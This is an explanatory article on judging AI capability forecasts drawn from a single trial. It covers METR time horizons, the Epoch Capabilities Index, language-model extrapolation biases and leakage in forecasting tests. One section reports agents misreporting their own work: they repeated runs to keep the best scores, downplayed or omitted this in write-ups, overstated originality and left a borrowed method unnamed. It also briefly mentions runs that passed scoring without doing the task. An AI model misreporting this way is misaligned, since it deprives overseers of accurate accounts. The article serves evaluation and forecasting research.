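# Forecasting from a single short AI experiment: common errors and how to weigh the evidence

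## How one experiment becomes a dated forecast

A single-experiment forecast is a dated or quantified prediction whose main evidence is one trial, demonstration or benchmark result. It is usually about what AI will be able to do, or how that will affect jobs and output. Someone measures how much an AI system gets done in a trial, converts the measurement into a growth rate, and calculates when the growing quantity would reach a level that matters, such as the output of a department or an industry.

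AI systems now write many of these forecasts. An AI-written forecast is one whose reasoning and numbers come from a language model, whoever signs it. Language models also draft longer work on the subject. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) state that three language models did the primary drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

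### An invented memo

The memo below is invented. It imitates what an AI system might write when a manager gives it a trial's results and asks what they imply.

> In a two-day trial, our AI agents closed 120 software tickets. An engineer closes 2 tickets a day, so the agents equal 30 engineers. An earlier model closed 60 tickets in the same kind of trial six months ago. Agent capacity therefore doubles every six months. The agents will match the department's 480 engineers after four doublings, in 24 months.

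A ticket is a logged request for work, such as fixing a bug. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

The arithmetic in the memo is correct. The agents closed 60 tickets a day, and 60 divided by 2 is 30. The rest follows from two formulas. The doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double, comes from two measurements and the time between them:

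doubling time = time elapsed × ln 2 / ln(later level / earlier level)

With 60 tickets, then 120, and six months between them, the result is six months. The wait until the quantity reaches a chosen level is then:

time to reach the level = doubling time × log₂(chosen level / current level)

Going from 30 to 480 is a 16-fold increase, or four doublings, which takes 24 months at six months per doubling. The arithmetic is correct, so any error would be in what each number is taken to represent.

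### The links between the trial and the date

Seven steps lead from an experiment to a dated forecast. The table lists each step as it appears in the memo, with the section where it is tested.

| Link | In the memo | Where to find the check |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks sampled | The tickets in the two-day trial | Checking whether the tested tasks resemble the work being forecast |
| Quantity counted | Tickets closed | Checking what the throughput figure counts |
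| Baseline | An engineer who closes 2 tickets a day | Checking the baseline |
| Growth rate | One doubling in six months, from two trials | Checking the step from a measured level to a date |
| Threshold | 480 engineers | Checking the step from a measured level to a date |
| Date | 24 months from now | Checking the step from a measured level to a date |
| Claim about the economy | Left for the reader to supply | Checking the step from task gains to economic growth |

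The trial samples only a few of the department's tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different AI systems can attempt the same set. The memo's trial does not qualify as one, because "the same kind of trial" leaves open whether the earlier model faced the same tickets, or even tickets of similar difficulty. Transfer is how far a result on the tested tasks holds for the work that the forecast is about. In the memo's case, that work includes everything else an engineer does, along with any tickets that nobody thought suitable for a trial.

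Throughput is output per unit of time, such as tickets closed per day or lines of code per week. The unit of output needs a definition, because a "closed" ticket may be one whose fix a colleague has reviewed and accepted, or just one that an agent has marked as done.

The baseline is whatever the forecaster compares the result with: people on the same tasks, the same work without AI, or a simple forecast such as "the trend continues". The memo's baseline is an engineer who closes 2 tickets a day, but the origin of that figure is uncertain. It may well be an average over ordinary weeks that include meetings and code review. If so, no engineer was ever timed on the tickets that the agents closed.

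The memo compares agents with people. Many studies instead measure uplift, which is how much faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. In November 2026 METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a small pilot with a related design, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. The researchers gave every participant the same job, making a model-training script run faster, and eight hours of active working time. They randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the baseline was work with an older model, this figure measures the gain from one model to the next, not the gain over working without AI.

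The memo's growth rate comes from two trials, whereas trend data consist of many measurements over time, from several systems and preferably several sources. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimated that the capability of the leading models was rising by 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that would cover the true value in about 95% of repetitions of the study. The memo gives no such range for its six-month figure. An exponential curve passes exactly through any two points, so two trials leave no scatter from which to judge how far off the curve might be.

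The threshold is the level of the measured quantity at which the forecaster expects the event to happen. The memo sets it at 480 engineers, but the trial measured tickets, and only the baseline of 2 tickets a day connects the two. The forecaster then calculates the date from the current level, the growth rate and the threshold, so even an exact-looking date adds no evidence beyond those inputs.

The memo makes claims only about the department, but its readers are likely to go further and conclude that the company could do without 480 salaries, or that software output in general will grow at the agents' pace. People do read real measurements this way. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that, among the reactions to a well-known METR chart, chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace entire departments. The article points out that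 the chart does not measure how many jobs AI systems can displace.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The chart shows the time horizon of successive AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure to express benchmark results in terms of what people can do. Forecasters rely on it heavily.

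METR starts by timing people on its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scoring rule. METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's "human time" is the geometric mean of the successful times. This kind of average suits quantities that vary by multiples, and for times of one hour and four hours it is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an outside analysis by two Berkeley statisticians (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), reports that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

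AI systems then attempt the same tasks under the same instructions and scoring, typically six to eight times per task. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR's reviewers look for runs in which a system satisfied the scoring rule without doing the task, and rescore them where necessary.

The next step is to fit a curve for each AI system that relates its chance of success to human time. METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, and plots success against the logarithm of human time, so that the step from 5 minutes to 10 counts the same as the step from 5 hours to 10. In the notation of a March 2026 methods note from METR, slightly rearranged, the curve is:

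p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. For very short tasks p is close to 1, and for very long ones it is close to 0. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b controls how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely, with less weight on each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones.

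The same curve yields a horizon for other success rates. Solving the equation for t gives:

horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

Suppose that h is 12 hours, which is about what METR estimated for Opus 4.6 in March 2026, and that b is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. At 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25 raised to the power 1/0.6 is about 0.1. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon. At 90% it is about 18 minutes. A steeper curve narrows the gap: with b equal to 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. (Nguyen and Fithian work in base-2 logarithms, so anyone who takes a slope from their paper must divide it by 0.693 before using it here.)

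A forecast that quotes "a 12-hour horizon" without the success rate thus omits information that can change the figure tenfold. The formula gives about 20 seconds for 99% success in this example, but in a January 2026 note for METR, a main contributor to the 2025 paper warns that nobody can fit horizons at that level without much larger and better benchmarks. He estimates that this would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length.

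Despite its name, a "time horizon" measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can run unattended. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 12 hours may take an agent far less time. A 50% horizon also does not mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

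Time horizon and throughput are also separate quantities, and the memo has data only on throughput. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or copies of a model could divide them up. By the same rule, 120 short tickets are still short tasks, no matter how many the agents close in two days. Adding agents would increase the number of tickets closed but not the difficulty of the tasks each agent can do.

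To make a forecast, METR plots each system's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the curve fitting doesn't use release dates, so METR observed the exponential growth on the chart rather than assuming it. Extending that growth to a date requires the same links as in the memo. The January 2026 note cites a long-run growth rate of one doubling every six to seven months and a threshold of 167 working hours, or one month of work, which together gave 2030. The same note puts recent growth at about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every three and a half months, which would make the date considerably earlier.

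METR's measurements are still changing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest round, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this round adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original set. Individual horizons remain imprecise, but ErnestScribbler (2026) found the doubling time much steadier in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

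### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other widely used source of trend data is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. Single benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty, and models tend to reach the top of them within one to three years. The ECI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's documentation) into one scale. Its statistical model, described by Ho and colleagues, gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. The scale depends on different models having taken some of the same benchmarks, and a model needs at least four results to receive a value. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at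 150, and there is no maximum. Only differences between models are meaningful, so an ECI of 155 cannot by itself be converted into hours or jobs. A high ECI also does not establish that a model can do real work well. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the group's standard for its employees.

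## What goes wrong when an AI system writes the forecast

The prompt behind the invented memo contains two trial results and a question about what they imply. To answer, a language model must choose how long the growth will last and how wide a range to give, and two results are not enough to settle either choice. Researchers have tested how language models handle such choices. Their tests used stock returns, epidemics and economic statistics rather than AI progress, but they are still relevant to the memo because the model's task is also to make a prediction from a short series of numbers.

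### Too much weight on the latest numbers

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns (percentage changes in price) for each of a set of stocks, without company names, and asked it to predict what came next. They reused 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do in the following week.

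In these data, stocks that had recently done well tended to do slightly worse afterwards, but GPT-4o ranked such stocks higher. Its rankings gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, compared with about three times in the human rankings. The stocks it ranked highly tended to do worse. GPT-4o still emphasized recent weeks when it was given 24 weeks of history.

A further test used simulated returns for the whole stock market. The researchers varied the autocorrelation, or how far one month's return carries over into the next, from −0.9 (a good month usually precedes a bad one) to 0.9 (a good month usually precedes another good one). The weight GPT-4o put on the latest month barely changed, from 5.9 at one extreme to 6.6 at the other, so it extrapolated almost as strongly where trends reversed as where they lasted. For a reader of the memo, this means that a model's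 forecast that a trend will continue is no evidence that it will.

Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for ranges. They gave it up to 120 months of returns for a single stock and asked for three figures for the next month: an expected return, a low value with a 1-in-10 chance of a worse outcome, and a high value with a 1-in-10 chance of a better one. The range between the low and high values should contain 80% of outcomes, but across 485 usable forecasts it contained 69.3%. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns would have contained 78.0%. The expected returns were also too high, averaging 2.0% a month, compared with a past average of 1.38% and an actual average of 1.12%.

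People can do worse. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, chief financial officers gave 80% ranges that contained only 36% of outcomes. Stock returns are also an extreme case because they contain very little trend, whereas METR's time horizons have followed one for years, so extrapolating AI progress is not an error in itself. The problem with the width of the range is more likely to carry over, because the memo's prompt has no fallback like the 120 months of returns, and two trials are too few to give useful percentiles.

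### Stronger models can do worse when growth breaks

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that whether a more capable model helps depends on what the forecaster asks for. They compared up to 29 models from seven providers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and measured capability with the ECI. The models gave probabilities for yes/no questions and five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for quantities.

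Each kind has its own scoring rule, and on both a lower score is better. The Brier score for a yes/no question is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For quantities the researchers used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every level that the quantity might have reached:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

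Here y is the actual outcome, F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be at most z, and the bracketed term equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise.

A score on a yes/no question can fail to reveal that a forecaster's upper estimate is far too high. Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% probability that the memo's agents will match more than 60 engineers in two years, but one has a 90th percentile of 500 engineers and the other has 5,000. If the agents turn out to match 80 engineers, both forecasters get the same Brier score on the yes/no question, 0.01. The usual penalty for a 90th percentile that proves too high is a tenth of the overshoot, so the first forecaster loses 42 points for the upper estimate and the second loses 492.

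Merrill and colleagues report rank correlations between models' capability and their forecasting accuracy. These can range from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that more capable models forecast better. In a simulated strategy game, the correlation for quantity forecasts was 0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. For yes/no questions about the same game worlds, it was 0.45.

To find the cause, the researchers generated 50 artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health intervention brought them down. They gave the models only the rising phase. The correlation between model strength and forecast performance was −0.62, compared with 0.61 in a control series with linear growth and the same kind of sudden drop. The usual advantage of stronger models reversed only when the growth before the drop was exponential. In those cases, the stronger models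 extended the growth more steeply and raised their upper estimates to match, while their lower estimates hardly changed.

Real data gave similar correlations of −0.54 for COVID-19 cases, −0.67 for US house prices in the three years after 2005, and −0.59 for hyperinflations. The researchers had picked these episodes because their growth trends were known to have broken, so the figures cannot show how often models fail this way in ordinary use. Their measles data are better evidence of that, since they cover 1,339 seasonal records from US states between 1928 and 1962, including both mild and severe seasons. The correlation for measles fell from 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. Influenza, which rises less steeply, showed no reversal.

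A comparison within Meta's Llama 3.1 family suggests that the problem comes partly from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training multiplied the error on the artificial epidemics at least tenfold in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one.

Telling the models that the trend "may or may not continue" made little difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation and helped somewhat with house prices. Naming the subject of the data reversed the effect for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could identify the crises when the researchers asked directly. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Opus 4.6's reasoning mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but the model still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

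The memo resembles the rising phase in these experiments, with exponential growth, a distant horizon, and no information about what might interrupt the growth. Data on epidemics can't show whether growth in AI capability will break. If growth continues, steep forecasts will be more accurate, just as the stronger models' high estimates came closer to the peaks of the worst measles seasons. But a steep forecast from a strong model looks the same whether growth is going to continue or break.

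### Forecasts without reference data

The memo's prompt also leaves out the wider record, such as METR's time horizons or the ECI. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of how much that omission harms a forecast. The survey is a quarterly poll in which about forty US economists predict inflation, unemployment, output and other statistics. The researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, imitate the participants for every quarter from 1999 to 2023. The full prompt contained a participant's background, the economic data available at the time, and the median forecasts from the previous quarter's survey.

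They then removed these inputs one after another. The table shows the resulting errors as multiples of the error with the full prompt. The first figure in each cell is for the current quarter, and the second is for four quarters ahead.

| Inputs removed | Real GDP | Consumer price inflation | Average of 22 statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal background | 1.15 / 1.04 | 0.90 / 1.02 | 1.14 / 1.06 |
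| Background and current data | 1.37 / 1.08 | 1.09 / 1.02 | 1.31 / 1.06 |
| Background, current data and past median forecasts | 7.57 / 1.53 | 1.09 / 1.13 | 8.88 / 2.52 |

Hansen and colleagues summarise the last row as an error increase of "53–757%" from omitting past median forecasts. That range applies only to real GDP, and its upper end should be 657%, because the error was 7.57 times as large. The prompt also lacked all three inputs, not just the past forecasts. Nobody tested a prompt that left out the human forecasts but kept the current data, which would have isolated the forecasts' effect.

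Real GDP is a level, measured in billions of dollars, so a model given neither the latest figure nor a recent forecast must produce that level from memory. Inflation usually stays within a few percentage points, so a guess from general knowledge does nearly as well. Given this difference between the columns, much of the extra error in the last row probably comes from losing the starting level. The loss of the economists' judgement accounts for an unknown share. When the researchers asked the model to recall past values of real GDP, its error was 38 times that of the full-prompt forecast for the current quarter.

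The memo's prompt includes a starting level of 120 tickets but almost nothing about how fast such quantities usually grow or how often their growth slows. A model could draw on METR's or Epoch AI's figures from its training data, but the GDP result is a reason not to rely on that, and the latest measurements may be newer than the training data. Whoever writes the prompt should therefore include the figures.

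### Why good forecasting scores may not carry over

Language models have sometimes matched or beaten human forecasters in published tests. Hansen and colleagues used a language model to simulate economists. With the full prompt, the simulated economists had a lower average error than the real ones on 16 of 22 statistics one quarter ahead. But the prompt included the real economists' previous forecasts, and the model's training data covered the years it was predicting. The researchers told the model to ignore later information, and argued from its poor recall that it was not simply remembering the answers. When they ran the test on 2024, which was outside the training data, the model's median forecast was better on only 7 of the 22 statistics. Four quarters are too few to rule out chance, but a leak of later information into the earlier test would change the results in the same direction.

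A clean test of an AI forecaster would ask about the future and wait, which for a forecast of AI in 2030 means waiting until 2030. Researchers instead ask about past events whose outcomes they already know, and information from after the events can leak into the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens. A search tool limited to pages from before a given date may still return pages updated later. Its ranking can also leak information. For example, a search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became widely known only with the pandemic.

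The choice of questions can also give away the answer. For example, a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 could only have been settled as "no" in a 2025 test, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that a forecaster could deduce the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, in this way. For questions about AI milestones, the answer given away tends to be "yes". A 2023 question on whether AI would reach a milestone by 2030 can be settled today only if AI has already reached it. A test set of settled questions will therefore tend to reward forecasts of fast progress.

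An AI system can also score well on forecasting tests by copying human forecasts. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and often explain their reasoning. From May 2023, for example, users of the Manifold market were betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A language model that has seen the market's odds, in training or through a search, can match the human forecasters by repeating those odds. No market exists for the number of engineers that one department's agents will match, so a score earned with such help is weak evidence about the memo.

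Paleka and colleagues add that many outcomes in a test may depend on one shared cause, such as who wins an election. A forecaster that bets everything on one result will, if it is right, outscore a more careful rival on dozens of questions at once. Forecasts about AI similarly depend on whether rapid progress continues, so a few years of rapid progress would make any model that always assumes it look skilled. The paper does not prove that these flaws inflated any particular score, but it gives reasons not to treat past scores as a measure of skill at long-range forecasting.

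It is still unclear how the best current models compare with expert forecasters on such questions. The newest model that Merrill and colleagues tested, Opus 4.6, has an ECI of 155 and predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest values when Hong graded them on real work in November. Those two may well forecast better than their predecessors, but a higher ECI does not guarantee this, because stronger models tended to show the reversal.

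### When the write-up overstates the experiment

So far we have assumed that the trial results are correct. But AI agents increasingly run the experiment as well as interpret it, so the forecaster depends on their account of what happened. Owen and Bye (2026) examined such accounts for Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training on text, and gave each 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips. For comparison, they used a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

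GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both write-ups reported larger gains than these because the agents had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the purpose of the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were.

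Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion, but the effect on the forecast is the same. Suppose that the memo's newer agents close an average of 100 tickets in a two-day trial, that results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17, and that the agents ran five trials and reported the best. The best of five would average about 120, the number in the memo. With 100 tickets, the agents equal 25 engineers instead of 30, and the doubling time is about 8 months instead of 6. Reporting the best run therefore moves the date at which they match 480 engineers from about 35 months away to 24.

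The test involved one research task. Newer models scored higher on it, probably because their training data included the human method. Their reporting had similar gaps. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by adapting part of the published method but did not name the method, although it had searched for that name in the code it was working with.

### What to ask of an AI-written forecast

Five requests follow from this evidence. Researchers have tested parts of some of them. None of the tests used forecasts of AI progress.

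1. Ask for every input: each number, where it came from, how many runs the agents made and which runs they left out. This is sensible practice, and no study cited here measured whether it improves forecasts. The answer should come with logs, since it was the transcripts in Epoch AI's test that revealed why the agents had repeated their runs.

2. Ask for the same forecast without the experiment, in a new session so that the trial results are no longer in the conversation. The gap between the two dates shows how much of the forecast rests on the trial. If the date moves from 2034 to 2028 when the model learns of 120 closed tickets, a two-day trial is responsible for six years. Hansen and colleagues removed inputs in a similar way, but they could check the results against known outcomes. Here the request only measures influence. How far one result ought to move a forecast is a matter for a formula,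 which the section on weighing one experiment against the wider record provides.

3. Ask for a rerun with trend data in the prompt, including dates, several systems and any human forecasts on the same question. The economic survey supports this one most directly, since errors rose sharply once the model had no data at all. More data does not guarantee better use of it, though: GPT-4o kept favouring the latest weeks when it had twice as much stock history.

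4. Ask the question in several other wordings. Chen and colleagues tested this as a cure and found it partial. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or for the avoidance of human biases had modest effects. The best version summarised research on how investors over-extrapolate, and it reduced the weight on the latest month by about 30%. Rewording is more useful for finding out how much the answer depends on presentation, for example by giving the trial results once as ticket counts and once as a doubling time. Agreement between the versions is weak support, because all of GPT-4o's answers leaned in the same direction. Using a second model adds less than it might seem to, as the market forecasts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.74 and 0.67.

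5. Ask for a range, with a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for the date or the quantity. Researchers have tested such ranges and found them unreliable, too narrow for stock returns and too high at the top for exponential growth that broke. A range from the model is still worth having, because it can be compared with the spread of past growth rates. It also helps to ask what would end the growth, how likely that is before the forecast date, and what the quantity would then be. That last request is untested, but it puts a number on the possibility that Opus 4.6 mentioned and then dropped in its forecast for Brazil.

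## Checking whether the tested tasks resemble the work being forecast

Complete logs and a better prompt are of limited use if the trial's tasks differ from the work being forecast. The memo's agents closed tickets, but its forecast covers everything that 480 engineers do. Generalizing from tested tasks to wider work has been a problem for AI forecasts since the 1950s.

### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration

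On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. It translated more than sixty sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

The computer translated the 1954 sentences, but the team had selected them to suit the rules, and the dictionary offered at most two English equivalents for each Russian word. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel advising US government agencies, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It saw no immediate or predictable prospect of a useful system. The committee also found the 1954 sentences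 more readable than machine translations from about ten years later, when systems were working on general scientific text that nobody had selected to suit them.

In 1960, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation, gave an example of what such systems lacked. A boy finds his toy box, and the text continues, "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A dictionary and a set of grammar rules contain nothing about the sizes of things. Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach.

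In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this into a general objection, which he credited to Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal, so that more work of the same kind will eventually get there. Dreyfus quoted his brother Stuart, who compared this to counting a monkey's climb up a tree as progress towards landing on the moon.

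Bar-Hillel was wrong that good machine translation was out of reach. Language models now translate well and have no trouble with the toy box example. But he was right that extending the early approach wouldn't get there, since the models learned from huge amounts of text rather than by adding to the six rules. His objection shows only that a first step need not lead to the goal, and it is weaker against a long series of steps than against a single one. METR's time horizons have risen steadily for years, which is good evidence of continuous progress on tasks like METR's. Whether an engineering department's work follows the same path is a separate question.

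### What a short test leaves out

METR's tasks are a useful example because METR has documented their limits in unusual detail. METR describes them as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the existing code. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

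Automatic scoring also limits what a task can require. A program can check whether a fix removes an error, but it can't easily check whether colleagues will understand the code next year. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' performance fell substantially when scoring was based on the whole result instead of an automatic check.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's 2025 paper on further differences between the tasks and real work. None of the tasks involve working with or competing against others. Few require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few punish a single mistake. The environment tends to stay the same unless the agent changes it.

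Unpunished mistakes can have a large effect. Suppose a job has 50 steps, an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and any error ruins the job. The agent's chance of success is about 36% (0.98^50). If it can notice and repair half of its errors, the chance rises to about 61%. A test that allows repairs measures something closer to 61%, and a two-day trial ends before many errors would come to light.

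Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many solutions and training strengthens whatever scored well. Newsroom America reports that this has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Tasks that are easy to test are therefore also easy to train on, so a benchmark made of them samples the work on which models are likely to be strongest.

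In their 2025 paper on time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues tried to measure how far their test tasks differed from real work by scoring the longer ones on 16 signs of messiness. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin points out that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That success rate is long out of date, but even those tasks were much less messy than a research project.

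The main argument for transfer is that AI's abilities grow at similar rates in different fields. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different absolute levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. On this view, a benchmark is a fair guide to how fast AI is improving at a given job, even though it doesn't reliably show how much of that job AI can do.

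Witkin disputes even the trend. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of METR's longer tasks, had public solutions that models may have seen in training. If they had, scores would be inflated on some tasks and not others, which could distort the trend as well as the level. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation in how the analysis treated the human timings, but this doesn't address Witkin's concern, because uncertainty in the timings is unrelated to whether models had seen the solutions.

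### Longer tasks and judgement tasks at METR

METR's November 2026 update used longer and more open-ended tasks, which addressed two ways that tested tasks can differ from the work being forecast. Kinniment and colleagues needed the longer tasks because METR's old set gave unreliable time horizons above 16 hours. Some of the open-ended tasks depend on judgement.

Growth continued on the software tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase a year. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

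In one of the judgement tasks, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Designing evaluations, for example, is part of METR's ordinary work and has no automatic score. A model could write flawless code for an evaluation that nobody needs, because the designer also has to decide what is worth measuring, foresee how a model might cheat, and judge whether the result would change anyone's mind.

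The models have improved here too. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer ones such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, though the bar may be lower than usefulness to a working researcher. Two verbal grades a year apart do not give a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. A forecaster can therefore apply the 3.6-month doubling time to well-specified software work with some confidence, but has no comparable figure for work like evaluation design.

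### Success rates on work that staff delegate

An alternative to testing agents on artificial tasks is to record what happens when employees give them real ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) does this for the company's own researchers. It also counts code and experiments, which raise separate questions about throughput. The table shows the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported by EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

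| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months. They also help in interpreting broader claims about research agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, agents finished only about a third of the tasks in the 4-to-8-hour band unaided, so the announcement does not mean that agents now do several days of research reliably.

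The words "under human direction" account for part of the difference. According to The Rundown AI's description of the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human intervention. If that proportion still held in October, the 35% of tasks that agents finished alone would be less than half of all successes, and the success rate including tasks done with human help would be over 70%. A forecast of how much agents will assist researchers should use a figure that includes such help, but the memo predicts that agents will match engineers, so it needs the 35% figure.

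The rise from 23% to 46% is harder to interpret because researchers did not delegate the same work in March and October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain it. Success depends heavily on the kind of task. EconoTimes reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

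Suppose researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and the success rate for each never changed. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 47%, even though the agents were no better. The Rundown AI reports that troubleshooting and monitoring had grown as a share of what agents did by September, so this shift may explain at least some of the actual increase.

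A change in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. If agents improve from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones, but researchers respond by moving from 80% easy tasks to 80% hard ones, overall success falls from 50% to 40%. This is quite plausible inside a company, since people tend to give an agent harder work once they trust it with simple work. The time bands limit the problem but do not remove it, because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

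Anyone with a breakdown by type of task can separate the two effects. Let w be each type's share of the tasks and s its success rate, with M for March and O for October:

change in overall success = Σ w_M (s_O − s_M) + Σ (w_O − w_M) s_O

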